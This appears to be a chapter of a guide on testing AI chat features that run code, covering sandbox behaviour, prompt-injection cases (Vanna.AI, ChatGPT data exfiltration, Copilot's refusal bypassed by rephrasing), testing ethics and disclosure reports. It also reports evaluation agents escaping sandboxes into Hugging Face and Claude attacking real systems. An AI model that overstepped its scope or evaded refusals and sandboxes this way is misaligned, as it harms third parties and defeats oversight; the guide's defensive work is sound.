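The same behaviour can be normal in one product and alarming in another. Code in the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for other companies' AI agents can connect to the internet by default, although developers can block this or limit it to a list of addresses. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) found that ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced for paying subscribers in July 2026, also has internet access and keeps files between sessions. A tester who gets either product to contact an outside server has found an intended feature, but the same result would have been worth reporting from the container that Willison explored in January.

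### The dispute over GPT-4's code interpreter

In May 2023, an argument arose over whether ChatGPT's new code interpreter, the forerunner of its data-analysis feature, had vulnerabilities or was working as an intended sandbox. A user with little knowledge of security had spent about 20 hours testing it. GPT-4's replies falsely stated that it couldn't run system commands and that it could read, write and delete files only in one folder. They also stated that conversations were separate, but a file saved in one appeared in the next. The user published six such broken rules as evidence that OpenAI's security was inadequate.

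A commenter who had helped build the feature replied that users were supposed to look around and run code, as they could on a machine rented from Amazon. Neither the model nor the Python interpreter was the intended boundary, and nothing there was private, including the code that operated the service. Some limits only steered the model or kept users from jamming their own machine, while others, such as the lack of internet access, protected the rest of the world. The commenter explained that the file had survived because each user had one sandbox, which several of that user's conversations could share. The commenter agreed that this was surprising but saw no effect on security.

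The reply rebuts most of the six findings. A text file in the sandbox already stated that visitors could see and change the sandbox's files. There was also little evidence for the supposed rules, because the user had learned them by asking GPT-4 and later conceded that the model had probably invented at least a third of them. One reader called the set-up a sign of careless security, then withdrew the judgement after another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for users to take over the interpreter.

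Still, the reply depended on two outer protections, lack of internet access and separation between users. In 2026, researchers bypassed both in ChatGPT. A tester who accepts that the inner limits don't matter should test the outer ones more closely.

### OpenAI's rule for a claimed escape

OpenAI's bounty rules reflect the same view of the boundary. The July 2024 version excludes code that runs inside the Python sandbox and requires anyone who claims to have run a command outside it to include the output of "uname -a", a Linux command that prints the machine's name and kernel version. The rules give sample output from inside the sandbox, which shows a kernel dated 2016, and add that the only user there is called "sandbox". OpenAI treats the old kernel as the sandbox's identifying mark, though it might look like a missing security update. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quoted the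 same wording in November 2024 and found it more useful than the official documentation.

The sample may well be out of date. In Willison's session of January 2026, files in the container belonged to users called "root" and "oai", so output that differs from the sample does not prove an escape. OpenAI's procedures have also changed, and by June 2026 one of its help pages referred testers to its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy for what was in scope. According to SecurityWeek, the newer safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules with some additions, so a change in those rules could affect both programmes. The 2024 wording still explains OpenAI's reasoning, but the current rules are the ones that apply.

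A tester gets better evidence by running the same command through an ordinary request in the same conversation than by relying on an old published sample. If the claimed escape returns the same machine name as the ordinary request, the command probably never left the sandbox. The kernel version alone is less reliable on other products, because an ordinary container shows the host's kernel. The published sample may also have been in the model's training data, and the model could repeat it without running anything, so the output should come with a correct hash from the same session.

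### Five outcomes and what to do about them

| Outcome | Example | Is it a vulnerability? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented output | The box lists files but repeatedly fails the hash test | No | Report nothing; describe the test as inconclusive if it might still run code |
| Intended execution in a disposable sandbox | A data-analysis tool lists the files in a visitor's own temporary container | No | Report nothing, though a small shop may welcome a note that its add-on runs code |
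| A sandbox with secrets or unexpected network access | A setting contains a database password, or a supposedly offline container contacts an outside server | Possibly; it depends on what the secret opens or what data can leave | Leave the secret unused, check the documentation and report anything it doesn't explain |
| Another user's data | A file from one test account appears in another | Yes, even if no code left the sandbox | Stop, report at once and delete any copies of a stranger's data |
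| Access to the host | A command runs on the shop's own server | Yes, usually critical | Stop at the first proof and include output that identifies the machine |

*Outcomes of a test that asks a prompt box to run code.*

The rows run roughly from harmless to serious, but a sandbox that exposes thousands of customers' records can do more damage than a command run on a host that holds nothing of value. One test can produce several outcomes, and the report should rate the worst one the tester demonstrated.

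A shop's documentation will seldom show which row applies. The shop may not know whether its add-on uses a sandbox, and then only the add-on's maker can answer. A tester can ask neutrally, "Your box ran a program that I wrote. Is it meant to, and where does it run?"

### Vanna.AI: generated code without a sandbox

Vanna.AI, an open-source Python library that answers questions about a database, shows how the same kind of file list can be a critical finding. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the security company JFrog, explains how its researchers found the flaw. They chose the library because it let a model write SQL queries, and they expected those to be its weak point, but the most serious problem was in its charting feature.

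1. A visitor asks a question, and the model turns it into a database query.
2. The library runs the query and gets a table of results.
3. It asks the model for Python code to draw a chart of that table. This second request includes the visitor's question and the query.
4. The library runs the returned code inside the application's own process.

Charts were on by default, so an operator who wanted only answers from a database also got a feature that ran generated programs. The visitor's wording could influence the code in step 3, and step 4 had no sandbox. JFrog's researchers used this to list the files in the application's directory. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-5565. Tong Liu found it independently through the bounty platform Huntr, and it received a second identifier, CVE-2024-5826.

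A visitor who lists files in ChatGPT's container sees a temporary machine and their own uploads. With Vanna.AI, the program had the application's permissions, which on a live site would normally include access to the site's database. The ChatGPT case belongs in the second row of the table and the Vanna.AI case in the last.

The library instructed the model to reply with chart code only, but JFrog's researchers still got additional code into the reply. JFrog advises developers to run generated code in a sandbox and check the model's output. It also distinguishes "isolated" prompt injection, where the model is connected to nothing that can act, from "integrated" prompt injection, where the model's output drives commands or decisions. That distinction is too coarse to tell an intended sandbox from a vulnerability, because ChatGPT's code interpreter would count as integrated even when its sandbox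 works perfectly.

Vanna.AI's maintainer responded with a guide to making installations safer. The guide protects only the sites whose operators follow it, so a tester can't tell whether a website is vulnerable just from knowing that it uses Vanna.AI. One operator may run the whole application in a locked-down container, while another runs it beside the customer database.

### A model that says it cannot run code, and then does

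Some prompt boxes refuse to run a command, then run it when the visitor rephrases the request. How much this matters for security depends on what the refusal was protecting.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, runs the Python it generates in a sandbox. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) reports that Copilot refused to run programs that inspected their surroundings until researchers at the security company Rubrik found a way to make it run any code. This only gave them access to a sandbox built to run code. They later took the critical step of escaping from the container to the host, and found a path to a victim's Microsoft 365 data. That flaw, CVE-2026-32193, received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

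If Copilot had run the code directly on its host, getting past the refusal would have been enough for RCE. The same is true of the sales box if its only protection is a line in the system prompt. A tester should therefore report the refusal and how they got past it as part of the attack, and base the severity on what the code could reach.

A model's assurances are not reliable evidence of safety. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a demonstration with a customized version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and asked whether the data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT answered that it had not, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. Nothing available to the model showed that its container could send data out.

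### Data that may belong to a stranger

Output is hardest to dismiss as invented when it looks like another person's record. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) reports receiving what appeared to be a stranger's medical information during ordinary use of ChatGPT. Reviewers first closed the report as not reproducible, but OpenAI reopened it after an internal review validated a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". The company gave the report the highest priority, fixed the problem and paid $2,000.

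Uzonyi states in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data were real. This contradicts OpenAI's statement in the same disclosure, which did not confirm that the content belonged to another user or contained personal information. The reward and the fix are good evidence of a genuine flaw, but they don't show that a real patient's record leaked.

Uzonyi argues that companies should check such reports against their own records before closing them, and that specific, consistent details are a reason to do so. Those details are weak evidence because models can easily generate consistent but false ones. Checking is still sensible because a real leak would be serious and only the company can look in its logs.

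A tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by using two accounts of their own. They can put a new random string in a file on one account and check whether it appears in the other. As with a hash, a model could not plausibly guess the string. If what looks like a stranger's data turns up, the tester should treat it as real. Searching for the person named in the record would confirm little and invade their privacy further.

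### Files and passwords that only look secret

The 2023 tester found a folder with "internal" in its name that held the code for handling requests. A reader who sent similar files to OpenAI's bounty learned that they were not a bug. In January 2026, Willison found a username, "reader", and a password among the container's environment variables (settings that a system passes to its programs). These looked worse than the files, but the container used them to install software packages.

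OpenAI probably didn't intend to hide such a password from users who can run code in the sandbox. Its guide to hosted sandboxes says that generated code can read environment variables and advises developers to keep real secrets in a vault outside. The severity of an exposed password depends on what it lets a visitor do that they couldn't do already. A password that only fetches public packages from inside the container gives them no new access, but one that opens a customer database is a serious finding even if their code never escaped the sandbox. Trying the password would show what it opens, but it would also mean entering a system that the operator may not have opened to testers. The tester can instead report the setting's name and location, mask the value, and ask the operator what the password opens.

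Even if a password is harmless, the service behind it may not be. Willison's settings pointed to Artifactory, a product for storing software packages. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reported Check Point's further finding that containers from different accounts could exchange data through an internal package service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* identifies it as an Artifactory service. The containers couldn't contact each other directly, but one could attach text to an entry in the package store and another could read it. Check Point compared this to "a shared clipboard". OpenAI has since shut down the service.

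A tester with two accounts of their own could have shown, without reading anyone else's data, that the separation between users had failed. That result would deserve a report, but its severity would be hard to argue, since two people who want to exchange text can email each other. The failure was dangerous because one of the users did not have to agree to the exchange.

### When a third party writes the instructions

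A visitor alone in a sandbox mostly puts their own files at risk. Indirect prompt injection can let an attacker control code running in a sandbox that holds someone else's data. In Check Point's demonstration, planted instructions made a victim's ChatGPT session read email from a connected Gmail account and leave it where the attacker's account could collect it, while ChatGPT answered the victim's question as usual. The instructions could arrive in a prompt the victim pasted, a shared conversation or a customized version of ChatGPT.

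The demonstration with the medical records followed the same pattern. ChatGPT's container blocked ordinary internet connections but could still look up domain names, and the researchers found that these lookups could carry data out and commands in. The sandbox was therefore not offline as promised. A user acting alone would expose only what they already had, but if an attacker supplies the prompt, the flaw exposes the victim's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished the fix on February 20, 2026.

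An attack can harm users without escaping the sandbox or needing a network connection. Park showed that injected instructions could start a background program in ChatGPT's container, which then replaced the links in documents that the user uploaded later. The program stopped when the session ended, but a session could last for hours, and by then the user might have sent the altered documents to colleagues. A bounty reviewer who asks only whether the code left the sandbox would wrongly dismiss this attack.

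To support a higher severity rating, the tester has to show how the attacker's text reaches the victim. The report should state what the victim must do, such as open a shared conversation, and which data and connected services the session can use. OpenAI's safety bounty covers reliable hijacks of someone else's agent, and its security bounty covers access beyond a user's permissions. OpenAI can move a report between the two.

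A flaw can also be less severe if the attacker needs prior access to exploit it. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) covers a dispute over an assistant that runs its sandbox on the user's Windows computer. Researchers at the security company Armadin gained full control inside the virtual machine and removed its network restrictions. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer.

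Anthropic's answer is strong on the user's files, since a program running on the computer can often read them without Claude's help. It is weaker on Armadin's other concern, that security software may not detect what happens inside the virtual machine. The Copilot and Armadin reports both describe a sandbox escape, but only the Copilot attack gave an outsider access they had lacked at the start. It began with a malicious document and ended on Microsoft's host, while Armadin's attack began on the user's computer and escaped the sandbox only into the surrounding virtual machine.

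## How far a test may go

The working norm in security testing is to do only what it takes to show that a flaw exists, then stop and report it. A tester who has shown that a prompt box runs code should therefore stop there, even though the program might be able to read the customer database or reach another server, and showing this would make a more dramatic report. Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* limits testers on that bounty platform to the minimum data they need to demonstrate a flaw's impact. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of CodeAI, an education organization, asks for "a minimal proof of concept". A proof of concept is a demonstration that a vulnerability is real.

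### Reading Anthropic's guidelines

Under the research guidelines in Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026, testers should not exploit a vulnerability "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. They may not disrupt the service, generate heavy traffic, attack other people's accounts, or download or keep any data. A tester who comes across data by accident must mention it in the report.

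Anthropic's policy requires a working proof of concept with every report, so the company cannot mean its rules on data literally. Read that way, they would prevent almost any proof, because even a server's name is information stored on the server, and a tester who kept no output would have nothing to send. The rules are consistent with the requirement if a tester may run a command whose output is useless except as proof, keep that output for the report and leave everything else alone. A tester who doubts this reading can ask the company.

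It is harder to say how much impact a tester should show. Anthropic lets testers combine several flaws in one report when they need to "demonstrate impact", so it expects some evidence of what an attacker could do. A practical rule is to stop when the operator could answer the next question more safely than the tester. The shop doesn't know that a visitor's command can run on its server, so the tester has to prove that. But the shop can check the permissions of the sales box's account to see whether it can read the supplier database.

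That leaves a short test for the sales box. The tester gets a correct hash, then runs one command that prints the names of the machine and the user account running the program. The names help the shop find where the code ran, and the tester can then explain in the report what that account might be able to reach.

| Choice | Within the norm | Too far |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Calculating a hash or printing the machine's name | Changing, deleting or installing anything |
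| Files | A file that the tester uploaded | The shop's settings, logs or sales table |
| Accounts | Two test accounts of the tester's own | Anyone else's account |
| Persistence | A program that finishes at once | A background program or a scheduled task |
| Other systems | Reporting where a password is stored | Using the password to log in elsewhere |
| Traffic | The planned sessions, one at a time | Endless programs or rapid automated requests |
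| A stranger's data | Stopping and reporting at once | Looking further to count the people affected |

*Choices in a test of the sales box, with the shop's permission.*

A prompt box adds a difficulty to security testing because the model, not the tester, writes the program. A vague request to show what the program can access might produce code that opens every file it finds. The tester should therefore ask for one exact command and nothing else.

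A tester can run repeated sessions and stay within the norm by repeating only the harmless part. Ten or twenty requests to compute a hash can show how often the box runs code, while the command that identifies the host needs to succeed only once. For indirect prompt injection, the tester should put the planted text where only their own second account will read it, not in a public product review.

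If a stranger's data appears, Bugcrowd requires the tester to stop and submit a report immediately. It reminds testers that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply to the data they have seen. The report should give the time, the page and the kind of data, but not include a copy of the data itself. The tester should then delete any copies, including screenshots and saved browser traffic.

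The platforms' penalties are a weak incentive to follow these rules. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* lists an educational notice for a first offence of unsafe testing and a permanent ban only for the sixth. Submitting unverified reports on a large scale brings a final warning the first time. HackerOne can impose harsher penalties than these, but the greater danger for a tester who goes too far is losing the legal protection of the policy.

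### Proof for a bounty and the British proposal

Bug bounty programmes require evidence of a vulnerability, and HackerOne closes reports that are speculative, lack a proof of concept or show no impact. But *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an article in The Record, reports that the British government's proposed defence for researchers would require them to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They could not confirm that it was real or assess its severity. The article relies on unnamed sources briefed on the plans in May 2026. People in the industry told The Record that this restriction would make a report nearly worthless, because system owners routinely ask for proof.

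The two demands mostly affect different people. Britain's offence requires unauthorized access, so a tester who keeps to a company's bounty rules is authorized and should not need a special defence. The conflict matters for a tester without permission, who would have to rely on the defence and still convince the owner.

Stopping once a flaw is identified makes some sense in conventional scanning. A server's response may include the version of a program it runs, and a researcher can look up whether that version has a known flaw without exploiting it. Prompt boxes seldom reveal that much. For a flaw like the one in the sales box, the first clear sign is usually that a program has run, so identifying the flaw is almost the same as proving it.

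What a tester could prove depends on where the law draws the line:

- If the tester must stop before sending any unusual request, they can show at most that the site seems to use a component with a known flaw.
- If a correct hash counts as identification, they can show that code ran, but not whether it ran in a sandbox.
- Under a typical bounty, they can also identify the machine, which may show that the command reached the host.

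The Home Office's proposal reportedly covers only scanning of internet-facing systems, so even the hash test might fall outside it. Fully proving a flaw for a bounty takes only one or two harmless commands beyond what the proposal would allow, but those commands show whether the behaviour is an intended feature or a critical flaw. Belgium's rule suits prompt boxes better because it lets researchers do what is necessary and proportionate to confirm a flaw, which permits those commands but not copying a customer table. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining its proposal.

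### Is it right to test without permission?

Whether uninvited testing is ethical is a separate question from whether it is legal, and people who defend it appeal first to the public interest. Suppliers whose figures are in the shop's database have a stake in its security but no way to check it. At a Commons committee in February 2026, a supporter of reviewing the Computer Misuse Act argued that the Act stops professionals from "undertaking legitimate public interest activity" (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). This is a good reason to look for flaws, but not always on a live site, because testers can sometimes find the same weakness in a private copy at no risk to the suppliers.

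Defenders also point out that criminals test without asking. A spokesperson for the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, says in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* that hostile actors "move faster and with fewer constraints" than researchers. The argument is strongest for flaws that anyone could find, but it holds only if the researcher's discovery leads to a repair. If nobody reads the report, the researcher has exposed the site to an extra test without making it safer.

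A third argument for uninvited testing is that if testers always waited for permission, the least careful websites might get the least attention. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this some support. It describes how Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during tests, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and none of the organizations had noticed. Yet the most serious intrusion also exposed several hundred rows of a real company's data, which is the kind of harm that opponents of uninvited testing fear.

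The main objection to testing someone else's site uninvited is that the owner has not agreed to it. The owner may have good reasons to refuse that an outsider can't see, such as a fragile server or a contract with the hosting company. The test also puts the site's users at risk, and they have not agreed either. With a prompt box, that risk includes any unexpected program the model may write.

Uninvited tests also cost the operator money, because a victim cannot tell a test from an attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did all this before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of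 Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That intrusion was much larger than a hash test, but a small shop that finds an unexplained command in its logs faces the same uncertainty with less money.

Security reports can be a heavy burden even for operators who ask for them. Willison (2025) quotes the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complaining about worthless reports made with AI. The maintainer compared them to an attack that floods a server with traffic and wished the project could charge for the wasted time. A shop that never asked to be tested has even more reason to object.

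These objections outweigh the benefits when a tester could ask the owner or test a private copy. If neither is possible, a tester can still use the box normally, read the public pages and write to the owner about anything that looks wrong. Calculating one hash on someone's server will probably harm nobody, but the owner should decide whether to allow it. The case for going ahead without the owner's agreement is strongest when many people's data may be at risk and the owner has ignored a specific warning, but the test would still be unauthorized.

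Research ethics sets similar limits. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 as guidance for computer research, sets out four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Respect for persons usually requires informed consent, and beneficence requires weighing likely harms against benefits and keeping the harms small. Researchers who cannot get consent from everyone affected therefore have a stronger duty to limit what they do.

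### Judging LLMSmith

Liu and colleagues attacked 51 live applications in the LLMSmith study, which makes it a useful test of these arguments. In their ethics statement, they say they promptly reported every problem to the developers. They hid the names of the applications, some of which were popular or commercial. To avoid disturbing the public sites, they set up local copies for experiments on what an attacker could do after breaking in, such as changing an application's answers or stealing its users' data. The statement does not mention asking operators for permission.

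The work benefited the public, since the frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities. But the team found those flaws in the frameworks' source code, so most of this benefit did not depend on uninvited tests of live sites.

The live tests addressed a different question, whether the flaws worked in deployed applications. This was worth knowing, and tests on private copies could not fully settle it. Asking operators first might also have distorted the result, since careless ones may be less likely to reply and others might have fixed the flaw before the test. This is a serious scientific reason not to ask, although it helps the study more than the operators, who bore the risk.

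Not everything the LLMSmith team did was justified. One harmless command on each live server would have shown that the application allowed remote code execution (RCE). The team went on to test whether an attacker could keep control of the server or gain administrator rights, which is well beyond the minimum that Anthropic's guidelines allow. The operators could have checked both after receiving a report. The team could have stopped after the first command, reported the flaw and asked permission to continue.

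Seven applications ran commands when simply asked to, so attackers could easily have found them too. That is a reason to tell those operators quickly, but not to test for lasting control. Other researchers should follow the study in reporting privately, preserving anonymity and testing on local copies, but should not repeat its later tests on live servers.

### Who answers for an AI agent

An AI agent can run part of a test by sending prompts, reading the replies and deciding what to try next. HackerOne calls such agents "hackbots" and holds the people who run them responsible for any breach of its rules. It permits AI at every stage of the research but does not allow agents to work fully autonomously. A human expert must investigate and confirm each finding before submitting it. Bugcrowd also rejects AI-assisted reports that nobody has reviewed.

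Human review before submission protects the people who read reports, but not the website, because the agent has already run its commands by then. HackerOne addresses this with a separate rule that AI-assisted testing must not be unsafe, leave the permitted scope or generate excessive traffic. A tester who reads the agent's results only at the end of the day has little chance of complying.

The platforms have also begun to check who is behind an account. According to HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave*, testers must now verify their identity before they submit to a bounty. Bugcrowd asks for verification after ten invalid reports, and may suspend an account for 30 days after ten in a row if the cause is unchecked AI output. Bugcrowd's investigation found that some security firms seemed to be submitting vague reports from multiple accounts to train AI systems on the reviewers' decisions.

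HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) also make a company that tests through the platform responsible for everything done through its account. The company may not put vulnerability details or credentials into another company's AI tools without permission. Bugcrowd's code requires all testers to keep such information confidential when they use generative AI. An agent that runs on a commercial model may break either confidentiality rule, because everything it reads goes to the model's supplier.

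Individual programmes may be stricter. In May 2026, the maker of pwnkit, a testing agent, searched the policies of 590 HackerOne programmes for words about automation. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) reports that 22 per cent banned automation, 34 per cent discouraged it or urged caution, and 44 per cent didn't mention it. Only two programmes expressly allowed it. These figures are rough, because a keyword search can easily misread a policy. The audit also treats a policy's silence on automation as risky, although HackerOne's code encourages responsible use of AI.

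The law is less settled than the platforms' rules. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Alston & Bird, considers how the CFAA might apply to the person running an agent. If that person tells the agent to break in, the agent is only a tool and the person is responsible. If the instructions are vague, a court may ask whether unauthorized access was a foreseeable result. If the person deliberately avoids finding out how the agent gets its results, a court could treat them as if they knew, under the doctrine of wilful blindness.

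An unforeseeable intrusion is harder to prosecute. But Alston & Bird adds that earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could count against the agent's operator. After the widely reported incidents of July 2026, a tester would struggle to argue that an agent leaving its intended target was unforeseeable.

A civil case also suggests that a valid login may not be enough to authorize access. Perplexity's AI browser shopped through customers' Amazon accounts with their consent, and continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction, which was on hold during an appeal as of late July 2026. If the court's reasoning survives, a tester's own account would not authorize an agent that the website's owner has forbidden. The British proposal would apparently require researchers to run their tests personally, and The Record reports that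 it does not address AI agents.

### How agents left their tests in July 2026

While OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, agents running on those models entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had reduced safeguards and worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents exploited unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages and had an outside connection. This let them reach the internet and exchange messages, and they then searched for answers to their test questions. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

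Nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did so partly because they had no good way to finish. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Many agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed the scoring software required more evidence, so they continued for days without improving their scores. A human tester who keeps collecting evidence after proving a flaw makes a similar mistake.

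OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. The leaders who dealt with a security problem in the package service on July 5 did not understand the significance of this activity, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI's system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. The company says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff who respond to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

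Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had entered real systems in six of them. This happened because the instructions wrongly said that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. The error about internet access came from a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In four of the six runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company.

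In another run, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry because it believed the registry was part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, including one at a security company that Claude had never targeted. A tester who plants instructions on a public web page risks the same kind of accident.

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That is plausible for Anthropic's incidents, but clear instructions would not have been enough at OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's agents recognized that Hugging Face might be outside their task and continued anyway. One paused over this concern, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. An agent therefore needs both a written scope and technical limits that it cannot choose to ignore.

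The companies were testing powerful models without their usual protections, so an ordinary tester using a commercial product runs a smaller risk. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. But it also expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A tester who gives an agent access to a real website should take several precautions:

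1. Use a firewall that the agent cannot change to block every address except those the test needs.
2. List the permitted systems in the instructions, and say that the add-on maker's and model supplier's systems are off limits unless they have agreed.
3. Define success as one matching hash, limit the number of attempts, and tell the agent that finding nothing is an acceptable result.
4. Give the agent only the test accounts, and no other passwords.
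5. Watch the run, approve each command before the agent sends it to the prompt box, and stop if anything unexpected happens.

The firewall controls only what the agent contacts directly. If the prompt box can run code, the agent can make the shop's server connect to another machine, and the tester's firewall will detect only an ordinary request to the shop. OpenAI's agents got out in much the same way, through a service they had permission to use. The tester therefore has to check both where the agent sends each command and what the command will make the server do.

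## Reporting the finding and getting it checked

A tester who has shown that a prompt box runs commands often doesn't know whose mistake made this possible. A shop's sales box, for example, may depend on the shop's own code, an open-source library, another company's model and a rented server. The report should go to both whoever runs the site and whoever can fix the faulty part. If the fault is in the library, the shop can switch off the box within minutes to protect its own site. The library's developers may need weeks to release a fix, but it will protect every site that installs it.

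### Choosing the recipient

| Likely place of the flaw | Typical evidence | Who should get a report |
|---|---|---|
| The website's own set-up | A private copy of the same library is safe with its standard settings | The website's owner |
| The library or framework | A private copy with standard settings has the flaw | The library's maintainers, and the owner of any site known to be exposed |
| A chatbot add-on | The browser sends the conversation to the add-on maker's domain | The add-on's maker, and the website's owner |
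| The model or its supplier's tools | The same fault appears in the supplier's own product | The model's supplier |
| The hosting | Code gets out of a container that the hosting company promised to isolate | The hosting company, and the website's owner |

*Recipients for different kinds of finding.*

The model's supplier is often the wrong place to report the finding. If a shop's prompt box uses an Anthropic model and runs a program without a sandbox, Anthropic cannot repair the shop's server, and its reviewers would probably treat the report as an out-of-scope jailbreak. A supplier does need a report when its own tools fail, for instance if a container that OpenAI rents to the shop shows one customer's files to another.

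For open-source components, OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* recommends reporting to the maintainers, who write the patch and notify the software's users. The tester should report privately, because attackers can read a project's public bug list. The site's owner may need a separate warning, because some remedies, like Vanna.AI's installation guide, work only if operators act on them.

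Each report should include only what its recipient needs. The shop needs the page address, the test account and the times of the requests. The library's maintainers need the version number and a demonstration on a private copy, but not the shop's name. Withholding the name helps protect the shop's suppliers, because fewer people will know that its site is vulnerable. The shop may also have permitted the test on condition that the findings stay confidential, so the tester should ask the shop before telling anyone else.

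If the flaw affects hundreds of sites or several companies, a coordinator can contact them. One is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which published the PandasAI warning. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director there, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who spot a problem in one system are not checking whether other vendors' products "share the same structural weakness". Her team can check for this, assign CVE identifiers and publish notes for everyone affected.

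### What the report should contain

The first person to read a report usually triages it by deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is and who should handle it. Companies' reporting forms vary in how well they show what this person needs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the longest form had 53 fields and the shortest, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, had seven.

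AI developers told the team that they need the model's version and the route by which the reporter reached it, such as a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms record only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, because that affects how urgently they have to act. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google collected this. A tester should therefore volunteer both, along with:

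- the affected feature and the test account;
- the number of attempts and successes, with the full session log attached;
- evidence of where the code ran;
- what an attacker could do, with anything the tester has not demonstrated marked as untested;
- any data the tester saw or kept, and what remains to be cleaned up.

The report on the sales box can fit on one page. The version below uses invented details and omits the attached log, which contains the text of the requests.

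> Subject: Sales box runs suppliers' programs, apparently on your web server
>
> Affected feature: "Ask about your sales data", on the supplier pages. Test account: supplier-test-1. Permission: the owner's email of 16 November 2026.
>
> Date and model: 24 November 2026, 14:05 to 15:20 GMT. Your privacy notice names Claude as the model. The page shows no version.
>
> Success rate: 16 of 20 new sessions returned the correct hash of a new random string (95 per cent interval: 58 to 92 per cent). The box refused in three sessions and gave a wrong hash in one. The plan fixed the number of sessions in advance.
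>
> Where the code ran: One further request printed the machine name "shop-web-02" and the account name "salesapp". Your ordinary pages carry the same machine name in their headers, so this is probably your web server. Could you confirm this?
>
> Impact: A supplier can run a program under the "salesapp" account. I did not test whether that account can read the database password or other suppliers' figures. You can check this safely from its permissions.
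>
> Data seen: I saw only the machine and account names. The test opened no files or sales records.
>
> Cleanup: The programs finished at once and created no files, so nothing on your server needs removing. The log is in an encrypted folder, and I will delete it after the fix.
>
> Suggested first step: I suggest preventing the box from running programs until it has a sandbox.
>
> Publication plans: Nobody else knows about this. I may publish a short article after the fix, on a date agreed with you. If the box uses an open-source library, its developers may also need a report.

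The entry on impact is the most important. If a tester states a plausible guess as fact, such as that every supplier's figures are exposed, and the shop then finds that the account has no access to the database, it may doubt the rest of the report as well.

Sexual images of children, real or generated, are an exception to the advice on evidence. A tester who finds them should not attach them to the report, because possessing or sending them can be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the reporting systems they studied warned people about this.

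### The Uzonyi case

A hash can prove that a program ran, but nothing comparable exists for a tester who unexpectedly receives what looks like a stranger's data. Uzonyi's report to OpenAI, introduced earlier, shows how hard it is to get such a finding checked. Uzonyi, an independent researcher who leads a programming school, reconstructed what happened from Bugcrowd's activity log:

1. During ordinary use of ChatGPT, he received detailed medical information that had not come from his account or his uploads. He reported it as a failure to keep users' data apart.
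2. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible", explaining that it had too little information to repeat the finding, and asked for proof of impact.
3. He sent a second report insisting that the data were real. Reviewers marked it as a duplicate.
4. He sent a third, with a title that began "URGENT: CRITICAL DATA BREACH" and blamed prompt injection. He later acknowledged that there had been no injection.
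5. OpenAI reopened the closed report after its internal review confirmed an underlying technical issue. It fixed the issue, rated the report P1, Bugcrowd's highest priority, and paid him $2,000.
6. He asked when he could publish. OpenAI replied that its analysis was still under way, and that for now he could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award.

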